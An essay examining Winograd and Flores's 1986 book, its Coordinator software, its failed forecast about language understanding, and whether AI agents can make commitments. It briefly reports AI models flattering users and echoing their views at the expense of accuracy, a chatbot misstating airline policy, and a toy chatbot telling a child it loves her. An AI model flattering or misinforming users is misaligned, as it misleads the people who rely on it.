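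The "Decline" item on the Coordinator's menu shows why her question matters. The program offers it for every request, whether the request comes from an assistant or the head of the company. Flores and colleagues knew that this equality was only formal, since people have to judge whether they can safely refuse a particular person. Winograd had also written in 1987 that new technology could make it easier to monitor workers' performance in detail, and that the language/action perspective did not explain how authority is established and maintained. A clerk who doesn't dare to decline a request will promise to fulfill it, and if the clerk can't, the program will keep a dated record of the broken promise.

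Winograd's practical answer was to involve the staff in design. By 1994 Action Technologies was offering a graphical tool for designing workflows, with methods for involving their users. Staff could help decide which steps a hiring procedure needed and who should carry them out, but they still had to describe those steps as requests, commitments and declarations of completion.

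## Tools for people instead of intelligent agents

When *Understanding Computers and Cognition* came out in 1986, companies and governments were spending heavily on AI. Many researchers were building expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists to problems such as diagnosing an infection. Others were building natural-language interfaces, which let people question a database in ordinary English. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, describes the project's goal as computers "closer to people in their communication and knowledge processing capabilities", and says that Western researchers, shocked at first, quickly reoriented their work to match.

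In 1983 The New York Review of Books quoted a book jacket that promised machines able to "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and understand speech and writing. Some AI researchers disliked such promises too. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the "unrealistic expectations" with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Winograd and Flores rejected the goal of building such machines.

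Winograd and Flores disagreed with AI researchers about what computers are for. Suppose a heating company wants to repair boilers faster. An expert-system builder would collect rules from its best technician for a program that identifies the faulty part. Winograd and Flores regarded computers as "equipment for language". A designer following them would therefore start with the calls among customers, technicians and parts suppliers, and ask who was waiting for whom.

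Winograd and Flores also disagreed with the builders of natural-language systems about who should interpret language. The builders knew that interpretation was hard. One lesson listed in Computers and People (1987) was that a system must supply what the speaker wants to know, which the words may not reveal. A clerk who types "Who is Mr. Jones?" may want his job title or may need to know whether he can sign for a delivery. The builders saw this as more analysis for the program to do, while Winograd and Flores left it to people, as in the Coordinator.

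In a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Creativity and commitment*, Winograd and Flores write that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", though it can convey the commitments of its designers. If an expert system recommends the wrong drug, responsibility therefore lies with the doctor, the hospital or the people who wrote the rules, though calling the program an expert makes this easier to forget.

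### Why a limited imitation fails badly

Besides their philosophical objections to making computers imitate people, Winograd and Flores had a practical one. They thought a partial imitation would fail in ways its users could neither predict nor understand. Their example was DOCTOR, a 1960s program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. If someone typed "I am swallowing poison," the program asked how long they had been swallowing poison.

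The user could not have predicted this failure from the earlier conversation. A person who could ask sensible questions about someone's mother would also know what poison does, so the user reasonably expects the program to know too. Winograd and Flores call such failures "apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns".

A search box that matches exact words will miss an e-mail about "invoices" if the user types "bills", but a user who knows how the search works can see what went wrong and try another word. The program does the searching quickly, while the user supplies the knowledge that the two words can mean the same thing. Winograd and Flores wanted this kind of tool, designed to make full use of human perception and understanding without attributing those abilities to the computer.

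O'Malley thought the Coordinator was open to the same criticism as natural-language interfaces, because its designers had also built a theory of conversation into the program. But unlike those interfaces, the Coordinator displays its categories in a menu, so a user whose message doesn't fit can at least see why.

A harder problem for the argument is that it applies only to limited imitations of people. If a program imitated people well enough, users' expectations of it would mostly be right. Winograd and Flores therefore had to show that every imitation would stay limited, and they relied on the claim that a program has only the distinctions its programmers spelled out.

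### The reviews of 1987

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book in 1987, together with a response. André Vellino and Lucy Suchman each wrote one. Stefik and Bobrow (1987) wrote another, *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a year after their article on inflated expectations. Clancey (1986), who built expert systems at Stanford, wrote the fourth, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition*, which he had circulated with the subtitle "a favorable interpretation". He found many of the arguments convincing, but thought that Winograd and Flores understated the role of representations when people stop to reflect before acting, and ignored the practical benefits of expert systems.

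The online study note *On understanding computers and cognition* summarizes Winograd and Flores's response to the book's reviewers. They used their own theory of language to explain why the reviewers had read the book so differently. "Language does not convey information," they wrote, but evokes an understanding that depends on what the listener already brings to it. They approvingly quoted Clancey's remark that the book was "anti-illusion, not anti-technology", and argued that it would be foolish to ignore the rationalistic tradition just because nobody could define it precisely.

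The point about listening reasonably explains why readers differ, but it can't show that a critic is wrong, because it would apply equally to a reviewer who had misread the book and to one who had found a real mistake in it. O'Malley's complaint that the book caricatured AI research needed a different kind of answer, such as examples of researchers who held the views the book attacked.

### The forecast about language

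O'Malley reports that Winograd and Flores saw little future in natural-language understanding or machine translation. They were wrong. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, now translate between many languages, answer questions on almost any subject and write working software from a description in plain English. If a user writes that someone is swallowing poison, a current model will normally respond with advice to get emergency help.

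Even the weaker models of two years ago were quite capable. In *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov (2024) describes having ChatGPT write the code for a language-learning app, which he made in an afternoon without knowing how to program. In fifteen minutes the app produced sixty stories across six languages, with hours of audio, and kept repeating the words he had trouble remembering.

Winograd and Flores made this mistake even though they had considered programs that learn. They described the kind closest to today's models as a program that starts with a fixed structure and improves its score only by changing numerical weights within it. According to Rutgers University's notes, they thought this wasn't enough because the programmer has already chosen the representation, so no new distinctions can emerge.

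But developers train language models in much this way. They fix a network's structure, then let a training procedure adjust billions of weights until the network gets better at predicting text. Nobody programs in the fact that "water" in a question about a refrigerator usually means water to drink. The network learns such things from text by people who took them for granted. Winograd and Flores had good reason to think that programmers could never write down the whole background, but it didn't follow that a program couldn't acquire enough of it to use language well.

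Winograd has since described the book's claim more narrowly. In an interview for The Outline's *Is artificial intelligence going off the rails?*, about thirty years after publication, he said that the book criticized the representational approach and "was not a statement about whether, in general principles, there could be an AI". He was agnostic about whether the techniques then in use would lead to human-like AI, but he thought such AI possible in principle because everything in his head was physical. This fairly describes most of the book's argument, but it doesn't fit the book's flat statement that nobody can construct machines that exhibit intelligent behavior, or its dismissal of learning by adjusting weights.

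A defender could appeal instead to the book's definition of understanding as "a commitment to carry out a dialog" in which new distinctions can emerge. On that definition, a program that answers perfectly but commits itself to nothing doesn't understand. This position is consistent, but it doesn't make the forecast correct, because a person who wants a contract translated needs an accurate translation whether or not the translator understands in this sense. Current models can also adopt new distinctions in conversation. If a dietitian tells a model to treat cholesterol separately from the other dietary restrictions, it will sort the patients accordingly.

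The warning about incomprehensible failures has lasted better. Winograd's slides for an October 2025 talk at the Topos Institute, *What's up with AI*, cite an analysis that found AI models were 50% more sycophantic than humans. The models flattered users and echoed their views, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. A user can see that something is wrong with DOCTOR's question about poison, but someone whose bad business plan is praised may not notice the failure.

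### Whether a computer can make a promise

The claim about commitment has become a practical matter now that personal software agents can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases for their users, through accounts the users have connected.

Suppose Ruth, who needed the financial report for her Thursday meeting, tells such an agent to arrange lunch for the meeting. The agent e-mails a caterer, orders twenty meals and says that Ruth's office will pay on delivery. The caterer buys the food. If Ruth then moves the meeting and the agent fails to cancel the order, the caterer will expect Ruth or her company to pay, even though the software made the promise.

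A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view of a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

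The commitment now comes about differently. To promise something through the Coordinator, a user had to select "Promise". Ruth's agent interpreted her request, chose the terms and wrote the message to the caterer, which she may never read although she has to answer for it. A designer who followed the book would want Ruth to know when the agent was about to commit her, and to what. The designer would also have to decide which commitments needed her approval, because asking about every one would make the agent nearly useless.

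In *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse uses the account of commitment to discuss current AI. He argues that "a promise is not a piece of information" but a way for people to shape the future together. His example is a ride-sharing app, which works because a passenger's request and a driver's promise coordinate what they do. The app carries the messages, but if the driver doesn't arrive, the passenger has a complaint against the driver or the company.

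Software for coordinating agents has some of the Coordinator's structure. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass work to one another, a task's states include submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, rejected and canceled. The agent doing the work marks it completed, and the protocol lacks a separate state in which the requester declares satisfaction, which Winograd and Flores considered essential. If Ruth's lunches arrive without the vegetarian meals she expected, the record can still show the task as completed.

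A good case against the word "never" starts from the book's own theory. Companies make promises, and nobody checks whether a company has feelings about them. A company can commit itself because it has a name and assets, and because courts will enforce its promises. If commitment means being answerable to others, people could give software a similar standing. They might give an agent a public record of the promises it had kept and a deposit that the caterer could claim against if it broke one.

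Winograd and Flores could reply that the deposit would be somebody's money, and that a company's promises also depend on people who can decide to keep them. That is true of companies and agents today, and it is a good reason to keep asking which person is responsible for an agent's promise. But people made these arrangements and could change them, so the reply supports the claim that computers do not make commitments better than the claim that they never can.

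### Helping people or doing the work for them

The preference for tools that support people doesn't depend on the failed forecast. A bank manager could believe that a model understands every word of a loan application and still want a person to make the decision. Winograd discussed loans in his interview with strategy+business, and said that once an algorithm decides, the only human considerations are those somebody put into it, and there is no longer "a person in the loop". A better algorithm might make fairer decisions, but it wouldn't by itself give a rejected applicant anyone to talk to.

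Success with language has also produced better tools. Morozov's app generates prose, which Winograd and Flores would have called imitating a human ability, but Morozov uses it to improve his own German. Adam Cheyer, who developed Apple's voice assistant Siri, told strategy+business that Siri's emphasis was "purposely on the human augmentation side" and that Winograd's change of direction had influenced him. A conversational program can now either imitate people or assist them, depending on what people use it for, though in 1986 it was natural to treat these as rival projects.

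The best argument for agents is that people often just want the job done. Ruth doesn't want to become better at ordering lunch. If an agent does it more cheaply and makes fewer mistakes, keeping her involved wastes her time, and in medicine, insisting on human involvement could lead to deaths. This argument seems right for errands like lunch, but it is less convincing for work like the Norwegian nurses' review of their papers, which was also their chance to talk about the children.

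Morozov makes the opposite objection, that the program didn't move far enough from AI. He thinks that Winograd and Flores still treated working together as solving problems and reaching defined goals, and that the Coordinator would have suited the civil rights movement better than Occupy Wall Street, which had no central leadership. He wants computing to make more room for play and for activity without a fixed goal. In his reply, *Machines of Caring Grace* (2024), Winograd conceded that the Coordinator's marketing had promised efficiency, but said that the underlying philosophy concerned commitment between people. He added that Morozov had left out human care and concern.

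Tools for tracking commitments can also supply data for the automation they were supposed to replace. The blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) points out that a large store of people's requests and promises reveals patterns, and that Google was already using such patterns to anticipate what its users would need. An agent with a record of what Ruth had promised to whom could do much more for her, but her employer could use the same record to decide whether it still needed her.

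Winograd doesn't think design can settle whether AI enhances jobs or degrades them. In a recent profile in The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, he says it can do either, and calls the choice "an economic and business decision". That limits what a program addressed to designers can achieve, since they may build an assistant for a team of ten and later find that their customer has used it to cut the team to four.

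### Winograd's turn to care

In 1986 Winograd and Flores distinguished people from computers mainly by people's capacity for commitment. Winograd now talks more about care. One slide in his Topos talk lists ten familiar candidates for the difference between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and the next slide adds "Care" to the list. In *Machines of Caring Grace* he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn", and says it applies equally to language models.

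Winograd had already compared AI's techniques to bureaucracy in a 1987 talk, and Ruth, in *The AI We Deserve?*, quotes the essay in which he criticized both for "rigidity, obtuseness, and inability to adapt to changing circumstances". This criticism fits the expert systems of the 1980s better than today's models, which adapt quite well. In 2024 he emphasized instead that a clerk who says "I understand your concern, but the rules say..." may understand the concern perfectly, but the system gives the clerk no way to act on it. Winograd says that organizations remove judgment in this way on purpose. He says less about their reasons, which can be good ones, since an official who is free to act from care may favor friends.

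Winograd's practical advice, in The Almanac, is not to use AI "where human care is really what matters". The Topos slides illustrate this with a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly toy that contained a chatbot. Four-year-old Emma told Grem she loved it, as she told all her toys, and it replied that it loved her too. She then said Grem would live with the family forever. Most people can see why this is unsettling, but the advice is harder to apply to an adult who lives alone and finds a chatbot comforting, because Winograd doesn't say who should decide what matters in that case.

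According to the design newsletter Sendfull, Winograd used an image from Flores in a talk at Berkeley in spring 2025: people in a whitewater raft can't control the river, but they can learn to steer. The Topos slides use the same image and list regulation, alignment and "understanding the background" as ways of avoiding the rocks.

Winograd doubts the usual idea of alignment, which means making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. He calls it naive to assume that general human values exist and that people can articulate them. If people try to state what matters once and for all, they will be tempted to optimize for the statement. He borrows examples from Rousse and David Spivak, who say that raising a child or healing a quarrel between friends has no definite optimal solution. He prefers an incremental approach built on "guardrails" against particular kinds of response.

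This argument applies the book's point about background to values, and the history of language models suggests a reply. Models learned to use language without anyone first listing the background. Developers also train models on people's judgments of particular answers, which doesn't require a complete list of values. If a model can learn from examples what "water" means in a kitchen, it may also be able to learn what counts as a considerate answer to someone who is grieving.

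The reply meets the objection about lists, but Winograd raised another in 2024. He cited Escobar's argument that conventional technology design favors a single worldview that puts efficiency and economic growth first, and he traced the problem to how people collect data, train networks and deploy models. Someone chooses the people whose judgments a model learns from and writes the instructions those people follow. A family that grieves differently from them may find the model's considerate answer offensive.
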